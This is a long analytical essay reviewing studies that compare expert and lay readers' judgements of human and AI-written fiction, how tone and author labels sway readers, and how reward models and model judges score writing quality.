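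Chakrabarty and colleagues report these preferences as odds ratios, which make them look stronger than they were. They describe the experts as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing over prompted AI, which a reader could take to mean six to eight votes for the human text for every vote for the model's. For quality, experts chose the human text in about 73 per cent of votes, or 2.7 times as often as the model's. The odds ratio is a little over 7 because it divides the odds of choosing the human text, 2.7 to 1, by the odds of choosing the model's, 1 to 2.7.

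Separate results for each model are more useful to a developer. The table shows the share of votes on writing quality that went to the model's text.

| Model | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

Lay readers rated GPT-4o about as highly as Claude, but experts chose Claude's text over human writing more than twice as often as they chose GPT-4o's. A company choosing between the two models would therefore have had a clear favourite only if it relied on experts. The experts chose Claude's text in 43 per cent of comparisons (interval 33 to 54 per cent), so they may have thought it about as good as the human writing. Each model was compared with a different set of human excerpts, and weaker excerpts could explain some of the gap between the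 models, but probably not all of it.

### How far the results apply

Most people don't ask a chatbot to imitate a novelist such as Marilynne Robinson, and this task may have made experts and lay readers disagree more than they usually would. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so an accurate imitation would have them too. An expert may admire the accuracy of an imitation that a reader unfamiliar with the style will find hard to read. Both groups would probably want a maintenance report or an email to be easy to read.

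The votes on individual authors show that imitating a style well is different from writing well. In the companion paper, the fine-tuned model's imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro won 94 per cent of votes for style but only 49 per cent for quality. For Tony Tulathimutte, it won 18 per cent for style and 56 per cent for quality. Lay readers cast seven-eighths of these votes, so the figures mostly reflect their opinions.

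Like the paragraphs in LAMP, the excerpts were too short to test plot, pacing or consistency. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge this limit and draw no conclusions about longer texts.

The models tested are also old. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected the results to hold for later models because they thought model prose had not improved over time. Surge AI's expert judges have since scored newer models higher than older ones from the same companies, which makes that expectation doubtful. If the experiment were repeated with current models, experts might well prefer the human text less often, even without fine-tuning.

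The fine-tuned model had several advantages over the writers. It learned from the author's complete works, and its training used, on average, 583 times as much text as the instructions contained. The writers had chosen their authors and may have known the books well, but the study gave them only 20 passages. The researchers also generated a new excerpt when the fine-tuned model left out required content. They had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the model's excerpts, and they describe no such editing of the human ones. Since awkward phrasing was the most common fault writers corrected in LAMP, this step could have won the model some votes. The experiment therefore shows what a trained model can produce with some editing, which matters to publishers but differs from what it writes unaided.

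Another problem is that the judges were the writers themselves, who may have favoured prose like their own or their fellow students'. This would have helped the human texts in both conditions, so the 82.7 per cent may be too high. It would also make the experts' preference for the fine-tuned model more surprising, because they chose it over the work of people with the same training.

The experts also judged more pairs for quality, on average about 26 of the 240 each, compared with about nine for each of the 131 lay judges. By the twentieth pair, an expert might have started to recognise GPT-4o's habits and find them tiresome. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from how much machine prose they had read.

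### The reasons judges gave

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences and support it with examples from the texts. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well, was organised or was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage "moving" or "powerful" without saying what made it so. Experts wrote an average of 126 words, compared with 79 for lay judges, and quoted specific lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what the details revealed about a character, and whether an image suited the subject. They also objected to repetition and overwriting.

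Two experts compared a pair of Annie Ernaux imitations in which a girl from a poor family eats in an expensive restaurant with her father. In one version, the narrator says that "the hallmarks of the working class were written all over my face". In the other, she watches a richer girl eating and remarks, "In those days, I didn't know what yogurt was." Both experts preferred the second version. One found the first condescending because it kept explaining the difference in class, and the other expert liked having to work out the situation from the details in the second.

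The two groups disagreed on another pair. An expert liked an excerpt full of internet slang because the language revealed the character's humour and background. A lay judge had to reread it and preferred the other excerpt, which used simple language and was clear at once. Neither was mistaken, since the slang made the character more vivid but also made the passage harder to read.

Sometimes the groups reached the same verdict for different reasons. An expert and a lay judge both preferred the fine-tuned model's imitation of Robinson to a human one. The expert pointed to a sentence that builds rhythm by repeating a structure, while the lay judge quoted a line about a wild berry and called it beautiful. The expert's comment would be more useful to someone revising the passage, but the lay judge had also noticed something real about it.

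The wording of the question explains some of the contrast between the groups. Judges were told to assess quality by considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with coherence defined as how well ideas flow together. Lay judges who wrote that a passage "flows well" were therefore answering the question as worded, while experts more often added their own criteria, such as voice and the use of images. If the question had asked which passage was more original or more vivid, the lay judges might have given quite different reasons. Chakrabarty and Dhillon illustrate most of the differences with examples and don't count how often each kind of reason appeared, so it is hard to tell how typical these pairs are.

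The experts did not always apply demanding standards either. Some weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they or another judge had preferred a model's text. One writer admitted looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. The lay judges had said something similar. Even trained writers may judge by ease of reading when they have many short passages to compare.

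### Essays and five-sentence stories

For *Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings*, Crossley, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected expert and crowd judgements of 400 essays. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.397, so either set accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation in the other.

The difference can't all be attributed to expertise, because the two groups also used different methods. The experts scored each essay with a rubric, while the crowd workers compared essays in pairs. Bansal and colleagues found that these two formats can give conflicting results even for the same texts. Crossley and colleagues could have separated the effects of expertise and method by having each group use both methods. If the experts' comparisons had closely matched the crowd's, much of the gap would have been due to the method.

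Crossley and colleagues also tried to predict the scores from countable features of the language, which explained about 30 to 35 per cent of the variation in each group's scores. Similar features mattered for both groups, which they see as a sign that experts and non-experts judge essays in similar ways. But these features may account for most of the agreement between the groups. If both groups had responded to exactly the same features in the same way, that alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.32. Agreement on everything else, such as the quality of an argument, would then have added very little to reach the observed correlation of 0.397.

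In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people and 60 models to write creative stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Experts and lay readers rated the stories using the same method. The lay readers found the models' stories more creative than the human ones. The experts' ratings mostly agreed with automatic measures, on which the human stories scored higher for novelty, surprise and variety. The lay ratings depended more on the complexity of the language, including the number of words, while the expert ratings depended more on the complexity of the meaning.

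"Expert" means something different in this study. The two experts were graduate psychology students with some experience of creative writing. They rated all 431 stories, while 96 lay raters covered 273 of them, with five raters per story, so each lay rater read about 14. The number of stories each person read matters because the models repeated themselves. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories, while the most repeated five-word phrases in the human stories appeared only twice. The experts would have seen the models' phrase repeatedly, but a lay rater would have seen it about once and had no reason to think it unoriginal.

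So the experts may have rated the models lower partly because they had read more of the models' writing. The same could be true of the literary imitations. A simple test would be to give some lay raters the full set of stories and see whether their ratings moved towards the experts'. If they did, any regular chatbot user could acquire some of what looks like expert taste.

### Whose judgement should count

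One argument for using experts is that they agree with each other more than lay judges do. In the imitation study, kappa between experts on quality was 0.41 for prompted models and 0.67 for fine-tuned ones. Kappa between lay judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.22 across the questions about quality and style. Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that researchers should recruit experts for tasks like this.

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make a group useless, however, because pooling many votes cancels out some of the noise. A standard formula estimates the reliability of a group's combined verdict from the number of judges, *n*, and the typical agreement between two of them, *k*:

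reliability of the group = *n* × *k* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *k*)

For three experts with a kappa of 0.41, this gives 3 × 0.41 / (1 + 2 × 0.41), or 0.68. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the original lay group's kappa at 0.15 for quality judgments involving prompted models. Five such judges have a combined reliability of 0.47, and 12 reach 0.68. The formula was not designed for kappa, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a large enough lay group can be as consistent as a small expert one.

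Twelve lay readers might not be cheaper than three experts. Experts earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, so three of them cost $22.50 per pair. Lay readers earned about $15 an hour, so 12 of them would cost the same if each spent seven and a half minutes on a pair, which is about how long it might take to read two excerpts and write a short explanation.

High agreement among experts can also come from shared training rather than skill. Almost all the experts came from American MFA programmes, where students often read the same books and learn the same rules. "Show, don't tell" is an old slogan of such programmes, and both experts relied on that rule when they objected to the Ernaux imitation. They may have agreed because they both saw a real weakness, or because they had similar training. Several of the writers raised this concern, and one compared the sameness of AI prose to "the homogenizing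 impulse of American MFA programs".

A study could test this by adding experts with other backgrounds, such as newspaper editors, romance novelists or critics from outside the United States. If they chose the same texts as the MFA writers, shared schooling would be a much weaker explanation.

The main argument for using lay readers as judges is that most writing is for them. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that their college-educated readers represent the book-buying public better than MFA writers do. This is probably true for books in general, but it is less convincing for the literary authors in the study, because the study screened readers by country of birth, education and record on the platform, not by whether they read literary fiction. People who buy a Robinson novel may want the qualities that a typical survey participant finds tiring. A developer who wants to know what an audience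 thinks needs to recruit members of that audience, not just people without training.

Marco and colleagues argue that disagreement between lay readers can also reflect real differences in taste. A developer could respond by offering different styles, but couldn't do so with only a single expert ranking as evidence.

The case for trusting experts over ordinary readers is much stronger when a fault can harm readers who don't notice it. A patient may find a translated leaflet clear and still take the wrong dose because of a translation error. A single translator who spotted the error would be right even if nearly all readers were satisfied. The same applies to an ambiguous sentence in a contract, which each party may confidently interpret differently.

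A cliché in a bedtime story, by contrast, does no obvious harm if neither the parent nor the child notices it, and an editor's objection to it is mainly a matter of taste. The editor could reply that the parent has heard only one story and may tire of the same phrases later. These experiments can't settle that disagreement because none of them asked lay readers to come back and read more.

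## What sways a reader's judgement

The judges in these experiments explained their choices, but people don't always know what influenced them, and few would give a confident tone as their reason for choosing an answer. To find such influences, some researchers fit a statistical model to many judgements to see which features of the texts predict them. Others change one thing, such as the tone or the author's name, and check whether the verdict changes.

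### Readers as sets of weights

Marco and colleagues reanalysed five datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers, to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI fiction while others find that they strongly prefer human fiction.

| Dataset | Texts | Readers | Judgements favouring AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 122 film synopses, half from film databases and half by a small model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
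| HANNA | 1,056 stories by people and ten older systems | 10 crowd workers | – |
| Confederacy | 65 comic stories, 5 by people and 60 by 12 models | 10 creative writing students | 23.0% |
| Pron vs Prompt | 180 synopses by the fiction writer Patricio Pron or GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | 13.1% |
| TTCW | 48 stories, 12 from the New Yorker and 36 by three models | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

They described each text by 17 numbers, including average sentence length, a readability score, the range of themes and how much the mood varies. They described each reader by the weight that the reader seems to give each number. In its simplest form, the idea is

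liking for a text = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + (weight 17 × feature 17)

Suppose text A scores 8 for ease of reading and 3 for emotional range, and text B scores 4 and 8. A reader who weights ease at 0.8 and range at 0.2 gives A an overall score of 7.0 and B 4.8. A reader with the opposite weights gives A 4.0 and B 7.2. Both readers are consistent, and averaging their scores would hide each reader's clear preference.

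A simple sum didn't fit readers' judgements very well, so Marco and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader, using a random forest, which combines many small decision trees. Given two texts that the reader had scored differently, the model learned to predict which one the reader preferred from the differences in the 17 features. The researchers then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions and grouped the readers by the results, without using information about who was an expert.

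The readers fell into the two groups contrasted earlier, one that valued readability and vocabulary and one that valued themes, rhetoric and feeling. Most of the business students and crowd workers were in the first group, and most of the critics and professional writers were in the second. The creative writing students were split between the two.

On this account, AI fiction does well when its features match what a particular group wants. The business students' favourite synopses had features common to both human and machine texts. About 50 of the 61 machine synopses were in this shared region, compared with about 39 of the 61 human ones. Pron's synopses and GPT-4's hardly overlapped, and the experts' favourites were all on Pron's side.

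The account is plausible, but these data can't separate the effect of the readers from the effect of the texts they read. The business students compared a model with synopses from film databases, while the TTCW experts compared models with stories from the New Yorker. Any reader might find the New Yorker stories harder to beat. HANNA's crowd workers were also lay readers, yet they scored the human stories higher on every criterion, presumably because the best model in that study was GPT-2. In the Confederacy data, GPT-4 had the highest average score and beat the human authors on most criteria, although AI text as a whole won only 23 per cent of judgements. Readers with the same taste can therefore reach opposite verdicts, depending on which models and human authors a study compares.

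The weights can also be misleading. If experts nearly always prefer Pron, any feature that distinguishes GPT-4's synopses from Pron's will predict the experts' choices, even if they never noticed it. GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful, averaging 0.78 on the mood scale against 0.05 for Pron's. The weights could therefore suggest that these experts favour gloomier stories when they actually disliked GPT-4's plots.

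It is also hard to tell how well the forests fit. Marco and colleagues show accuracy only in charts, and the test pairs, though new, could contain texts used in training. Each creative writing student had read 13 stories, fewer than the number of features the program used to explain the student's taste. The vocabulary measure was also faulty. It divides a text's word count by another count, so it can't be negative, but its average was −646 for the human film synopses and −239 for the machine ones. The finding that lay readers like a rich vocabulary rests partly on those numbers.

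Marco and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment that changes one feature at a time could show what causes a preference. Studies that gave experts and lay readers the same texts provide more convincing evidence that the two groups want different things.

### Rare phrases and phrases that fit

Experts often say they value originality. A program can measure one version of it by checking how rare each sequence of words is in the text a model was trained on, and counting rarer sequences as more novel. This measure can also score nonsense as novel, whereas psychologists usually define creativity as a combination of novelty and appropriateness.

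*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the count with the opinions of 26 professional writers. The writers read passages of about 400 words, half from New Yorker fiction and half by language models, in which the researchers had highlighted short expressions. They judged whether each expression made sense on its own, made sense in the passage, and was unusual or original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. "He tended at cloud finger" doesn't make sense on its own. GPT-5's "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" makes grammatical sense, but a writer thought it didn't work in its passage.

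About 91 per cent of the expressions in the rarest quarter were not creative by this definition. The writers called only about 7 per cent of all the highlighted expressions novel, so a high figure was to be expected. Rarity helped predict creativity, and the odds that an expression was creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in rarity. But about a quarter of the creative expressions were more common than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses ordinary words to show how distant a couple have become.

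In the New Yorker passages, rare expressions made sense in context as often as common ones, but in passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, the rarer an expression was, the less likely it was to fit. Rewarding those models for rare phrases would probably produce more phrases that don't belong. Saakyan and colleagues saw a similar tendency in GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, but with only five passages from each, it was not statistically significant.

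They next tested whether these qualities predict which text people prefer. GPT-5 marked the novel and the out-of-place expressions in two sets of 450 comparisons. In one set, experts had chosen between trained writers' and models' imitations of famous authors. In the other, Arena users had chosen between two models' answers. An odds ratio above 1 means judges tended to prefer the text with more of that kind of expression, and below 1 means they tended to avoid it.

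| Expressions marked by GPT-5 | Experts | Arena users |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 1.88 (p = 0.014) | 1.24 (p = 0.054) |
| Out of place in context | 0.95 (p = 0.83) | 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

Experts and Arena users both seemed to like novel expressions, although the result for Arena users narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Only Arena users seemed to mind expressions that didn't fit, which is odd because one would expect experts to be fussier.

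Saakyan and colleagues note that GPT-5 was bad at finding out-of-place expressions. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the writers, it scored 13.5, compared with 41.3 for finding novel ones. They suggest that experts and the crowd may differ over what counts as out of place. GPT-5 and the Arena users might both have objected to strange phrases that a patient reader would accept. The kind of text could also explain the contrast, since an odd phrase may be a fault in a chatbot's answer but true to the style in an imitation of an experimental novelist.

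Experts and Arena users may not actually differ. The true odds ratio for experts could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5, a range that includes the Arena users' 0.77. The interval for the experts' liking of novelty also includes the Arena users' figure. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ.

GPT-5's low score may also be partly due to disagreement between the writers. Saakyan and colleagues report agreement of 0.78 on novelty and 0.72 on fit, using a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50 per cent. Like AC1, this measure can be high even when choices are random. Two writers who each picked 7 per cent of expressions at random would score 0.74, and at 8 per cent, the rate for expressions that didn't fit, they would score 0.71. The writers therefore hardly agreed on which expressions were original or out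 of place, so no judge could have matched them all.

### A confident tone

Tone can stop readers from noticing errors they care about. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an early test in which hidden instructions made several models sound cautious or authoritative, and simple or complex. One group of crowd workers scored the quality of the answers, a second marked their errors, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

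Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality score, but tone can't explain all of that, because the instructions to be cautious or assertive also changed the content of the answers. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model in cautious mode wrote that it didn't know much about the subject and described how to make ordinary gin. In assertive mode, it gave a recipe that included sloes, so readers had a reason besides tone to prefer that answer.

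A later experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), avoided much of this problem by editing the tone of existing explanations. People looked for mistakes in a model's step-by-step reasoning, and confident wording cut their odds of spotting one by nearly 40 per cent. Someone who caught half of the mistakes in neutral explanations would catch about 38 per cent in confident ones. The effect was largest when the mistake was an omission. Readers' stated trust in the explanations didn't change, so a developer who only asked people how much they trusted an answer would have missed this effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) raises the same concern about languages other than English.

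*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offers some early evidence that training on readers' scores makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained intensively on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the model Command at the same level of quality. The two models differed in other ways too, so the training may not be the reason.

### The author's name

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can also sway their judgement. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had each participant read one short story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. They told half the participants that a person had written the story and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Participants rated the ChatGPT stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing, but they also rated a story more highly if they thought its author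 was human.

In the published version, this experiment had 1,682 participants. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the ChatGPT stories scored 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement, and belief in a human author added 3 per cent. These effects are modest. If the human stories averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, 6 per cent would be 0.3 of a point. Without the spread of the ratings, the percentages can't be compared with effects in other studies.

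The experiment used only six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to the coverage quoted in *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*. Having many readers makes the comparison of those six stories precise, but one dull human story could account for much of the gap between the human and ChatGPT ratings. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger, because it comes from comparing readers of the same stories.

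In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each. Il Foglio reports that 39 per cent of guesses were right in one experiment and 52 per cent in the other. If the choice was between two options, 39 per cent is probably too low to be luck. People who are wrong that often can tell the two kinds of story apart but mistake each for the other. The usual interpretation, given in the headline of The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), may therefore not fit that experiment. Participants who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, while those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

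Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, builds a theory on a similar result for poetry, where readers correctly identified whether a poem was human or machine-written only 46.6 per cent of the time. The poetry study suggested that readers mistook the difficulty of human poems for machine incoherence. Read argues that people want to prefer human writing, so in a blind test they guess which text is human and choose it. If so, the test measures their beliefs about how machines write rather than what they enjoy.

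This may well happen in a quiz about AI, but it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers told the Villanova participants who had supposedly written each story, so they didn't need to guess, and they still rated the ChatGPT stories higher. Haverals and Martin (2025) provide further evidence in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version in 30 of these styles, then asked 556 people whether Queneau's passage or GPT-4's better matched the named style. One group saw no author labels and no mention of AI, a second saw the correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. Thirteen language models also did the same task.

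| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions even when nothing had prompted them to think about AI. Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models were more sensitive to the labels than people were on average.

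Part of the effect on people may come from Queneau's reputation, because the labels named him as well as calling the text human. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found much the same effect, but they tested only models. The comparison between models and people is also slightly uneven, because only the models had to explain their choices, which may have drawn their attention to the label. Still, the gap is large, and a second study, in which 14 models judged one another's texts, found a shift of 25.8 points.

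The clearest case is a version of the story that must not contain the letter "e". Queneau's English translator, Barbara Wright, kept to the rule, and GPT-4 broke it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's text in 29 per cent of runs when it was correctly labelled and in 64 per cent when the label named a human author. One model claimed that the text had left out the letter. People chose GPT-4's text less often when the label named a human author, 18 per cent of the time compared with 39 per cent, although only about 30 people saw each version. They seem to have relied on the text, since anyone can check whether it follows the rule. For a version in a stereotypically feminine voice, which had no such rule, the label changed people's choices more than the models'.

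The models' explanations changed with the labels. GPT-4o Mini praised the imaginative setting of Queneau's science fiction version when the label was correct, but criticized the story as too absurd when the label attributed the same passage to AI.

Researchers have found the penalty for AI authorship hard to remove. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments that changed the story's perspective, made the AI seem more human or presented the work as a collaboration, but none of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. A lower rating doesn't always mean people are less willing to read, though. In *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, participants read the first half of a story by GPT-4. Those who knew GPT-4 had written it rated it lower than those who thought it was by the acclaimed author Jason Brown, but both groups were willing to give up as much money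 and time to read the ending.

### Errors and tastes

One way to tell an error from a matter of taste is to ask whether readers would change their minds if they knew what had swayed them. Someone who missed a factual error because the answer sounded authoritative would want to reconsider. Telling readers to be more careful is unlikely to help, since they don't know what they missed. It is safer to have someone else check the facts first, and to ask readers to compare the prose only when both answers are correct.

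Two people can understand GPT-5's line about the embarrassed chairs equally well and disagree about whether it is good. A reader who prefers plain sentences to unusual images would probably not change their mind after a second reading. A developer can't correct that disagreement, only decide which readers the text is for. But a reader who dislikes a poem because it seems incoherent might like it after reading it again, and some of what looks like lay taste may be a first impression like this. Preferences for length and formatting can also be either lasting tastes or first impressions, depending on whether the extra words and headings help the reader.

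The author's name is harder to classify. Il Foglio calls the belief that a story is worth more because of the life behind it an "aesthetic prejudice". That label seems wrong for a memoir or a letter of condolence, because a reader can reasonably care whether anyone felt what the words describe. But a developer who wants to measure the wording should still hide the author, since the name doesn't change the wording. A model judge's score shouldn't depend on the name either, at least when there is a rule to apply, because a text with nine forbidden letters has nine mistakes whoever wrote it.

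Readers are learning to recognise a chatbot's style even when the author's name is hidden. According to Read, people on social media now treat em dashes with suspicion, although a few years ago they were a mark of good prose. We can't tell from a vote against a text whether the reader dislikes its dashes only because they suggest a chatbot, which is judging the author again, or is tired of seeing dashes everywhere, which is a real complaint about the writing.

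## Automated judges of writing

Training a chatbot on preferences requires scores for far more answers than a team of editors could read, so programs do much of the judging. One kind, the model judge, is a language model such as GPT or Claude that is prompted to judge writing. It needs no further training, so a researcher can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt. The other kind, the reward model, is trained on examples of human judgements, and changing its criteria requires training it again on different examples.

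The standard reward model is "scalar", meaning it gives each text a number and no explanation. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) contrasts this with generative reward models, which write a comparison of two texts before naming the better one. Their output can look just like a model judge's, but developers train them to reach the same verdicts as people.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Scalar reward models usually learn from pairs of texts in which someone has chosen the better one. The model scores each text separately, and a formula measures how badly the two scores fit the person's choice. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, use the usual formula:

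loss = −log σ(score of the preferred text − score of the other)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to single texts instead of whole language models. The table shows the loss for four pairs of scores when an editor prefers text A to text B, using natural logarithms.

| Score of A | Score of B | Probability that A is preferred | Loss |
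|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower the loss, so the pairs it gets wrong change it most. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would leave it the same. A high score therefore predicts only that a text will be preferred to texts with lower scores, not that it is good.

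The formula also shows how a slight preference among judges can lead to the same choice every time. If 60 per cent of judges prefer answers with a cheerful opening and 40 per cent prefer the same answers without it, the loss is lowest when the opening adds about 0.41 to the score. This accurately reflects the votes, but a developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will always choose the cheerful opening when the answers are otherwise equal, although two in five judges would not.

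### A reward model trained on editors' work

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM) on the LAMP corpus, in which professional writers edited models' paragraphs. They treated every edited paragraph as better than its original, which gave them 1,000 training pairs. The best version learned to pick the edited paragraph from a pair and, at the same time, to predict the score from 1 to 10 that a writer had given each paragraph. Because of the second task, its score for a paragraph can be interpreted without comparing it to another paragraph's.

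They tested it on the Writing Quality Benchmark, which measures how often a judge picks the same text as people did. The table compares it with two general-purpose OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Texts in each pair | Pairs | WQRM | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | One human, one by a model | 1,120 | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | Long stories by people and models | 144 | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
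| LAMP test set | Models' paragraphs and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | An acclaimed author and a human imitator | 300 | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Arena | Two models' answers, judged by users | 1,959 | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average of the five | | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

Much of WQRM's lead over o3 comes from Synthetic Mirror, a dataset on which a judge can succeed just by recognising machine prose. Pangram, an AI detector not designed to judge quality, scored 100 per cent on it. Without that dataset, the lead falls from ten percentage points to about four. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, the two judges were level.

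GPT-4o's score of 7.5 per cent means that it could tell the texts apart and almost always chose the machine's, since a judge that couldn't distinguish them would have been right about half the time. In an example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a language model compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux with a machine-written version. It chose the machine's version, in which the narrator announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me", and praised its emotional depth. Two expert judges had objected to the same kind of explanation in an imitation of Ernaux.

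Chakrabarty and colleagues then used WQRM to improve drafts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of both models trained on the LAMP edits found weak passages in each draft and rewrote them. They made 20 revisions of each draft, and the researchers kept the one with the highest WQRM score. Nine professional writers ranked that revision, the original draft and another revision picked at random, with three writers judging each set.

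The writers gave the top-scoring revision an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26, where lower is better. The random revision was chosen from those that scored at least as high as the draft, but the writers ranked it only slightly better than the draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the top-scoring of many revisions rather than from revising once.

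The writers agreed with WQRM about which of two texts was better in 66 per cent of cases, and in 72.2 per cent when the scores were more than a point apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55 per cent of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and about 80 per cent of the time when it was over three points. A developer can use WQRM to reject a revision that scores much lower, but a small difference in scores is weak evidence of which text is better.

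The nine writers came from American MFA programmes, as did the editors whose work was used to train WQRM. Their agreement with the model is good evidence that it learned that group's taste and could apply it to new texts, but much weaker evidence of what other readers would choose.

Another experiment shows that training labels directly shape a judge's scores. WQRM had been trained only on model-written paragraphs and edited versions of them, so Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and 80 by MFA students who had published in literary magazines. They gave each award-winner's paragraph a score of 10 and each student's paragraph 7.5. The retrained model gave the award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and gave language models working from short prompts medians between 4.8 and 6.6.

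Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in quality, but the model could also have learned to reward any text that looked human, because every wholly human paragraph in its training data had a high score. It rated GPT-4.5 no higher than other models on the short prompts, but that result is therefore weak evidence against the users who missed GPT-4.5's prose.

### Judging texts without obvious mistakes

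Reward models often do well on tests that include factual errors, unsafe answers or ignored instructions. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench to test them without such clues. Twenty language models wrote texts in eight genres, and a filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by a point or more, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

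Most of the judges did little better than guessing, which would match the annotators half the time. The paper's averages for reward models cover different things.

| Judges | What the figure covers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | Four models, both languages | 52.7% |
| Reward models that reason first | Three models, both languages | about 65% |
| Best of those three | One model, English only | 81.8% |
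| All reward models | All seven together | 58.2% |
| Model judges | Fourteen models, both languages | 53.9% |

The abstract compares 52.7 per cent accuracy for standard reward models with 81.8 per cent for those that reason first. But 81.8 per cent is the best result of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in its better language. The six results for the reasoning models average about 65 per cent, or about 58 per cent without that model. The best standard model, RM-Mistral-7B, reached 62.6 per cent in English, which over 1,200 pairs is clearly better than guessing.

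The comparison has other weaknesses. One of the four standard models, Nvidia's AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well. Its English results are identical to those of a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The texts in each pair also can't have been very close in length, because the standard deviation of length was three times as large for the preferred English texts as for the rejected ones.

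Ying and colleagues stress how much the judges' scores varied from genre to genre. On Chinese poetry, for instance, one reward model scored 18.2 per cent and another 81.8. But these scores equal 2/11 and 9/11, and nearly all the other scores for Chinese poetry are also multiples of 1/11. The benchmark therefore probably contains only 11 pairs of Chinese poems, which is too few to show that a judge fails at poetry.

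LitBench gives a more favourable picture of standard reward models. Fein and colleagues took human-written stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and used readers' upvotes as labels. They paired stories written for the same prompt and kept only pairs in which the more popular story had a clear lead in upvotes and was posted later, so that extra time online couldn't explain its popularity. The more popular story was longer in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer helped to predict which story was more popular. A reward model trained without this step strongly favoured the longer story.

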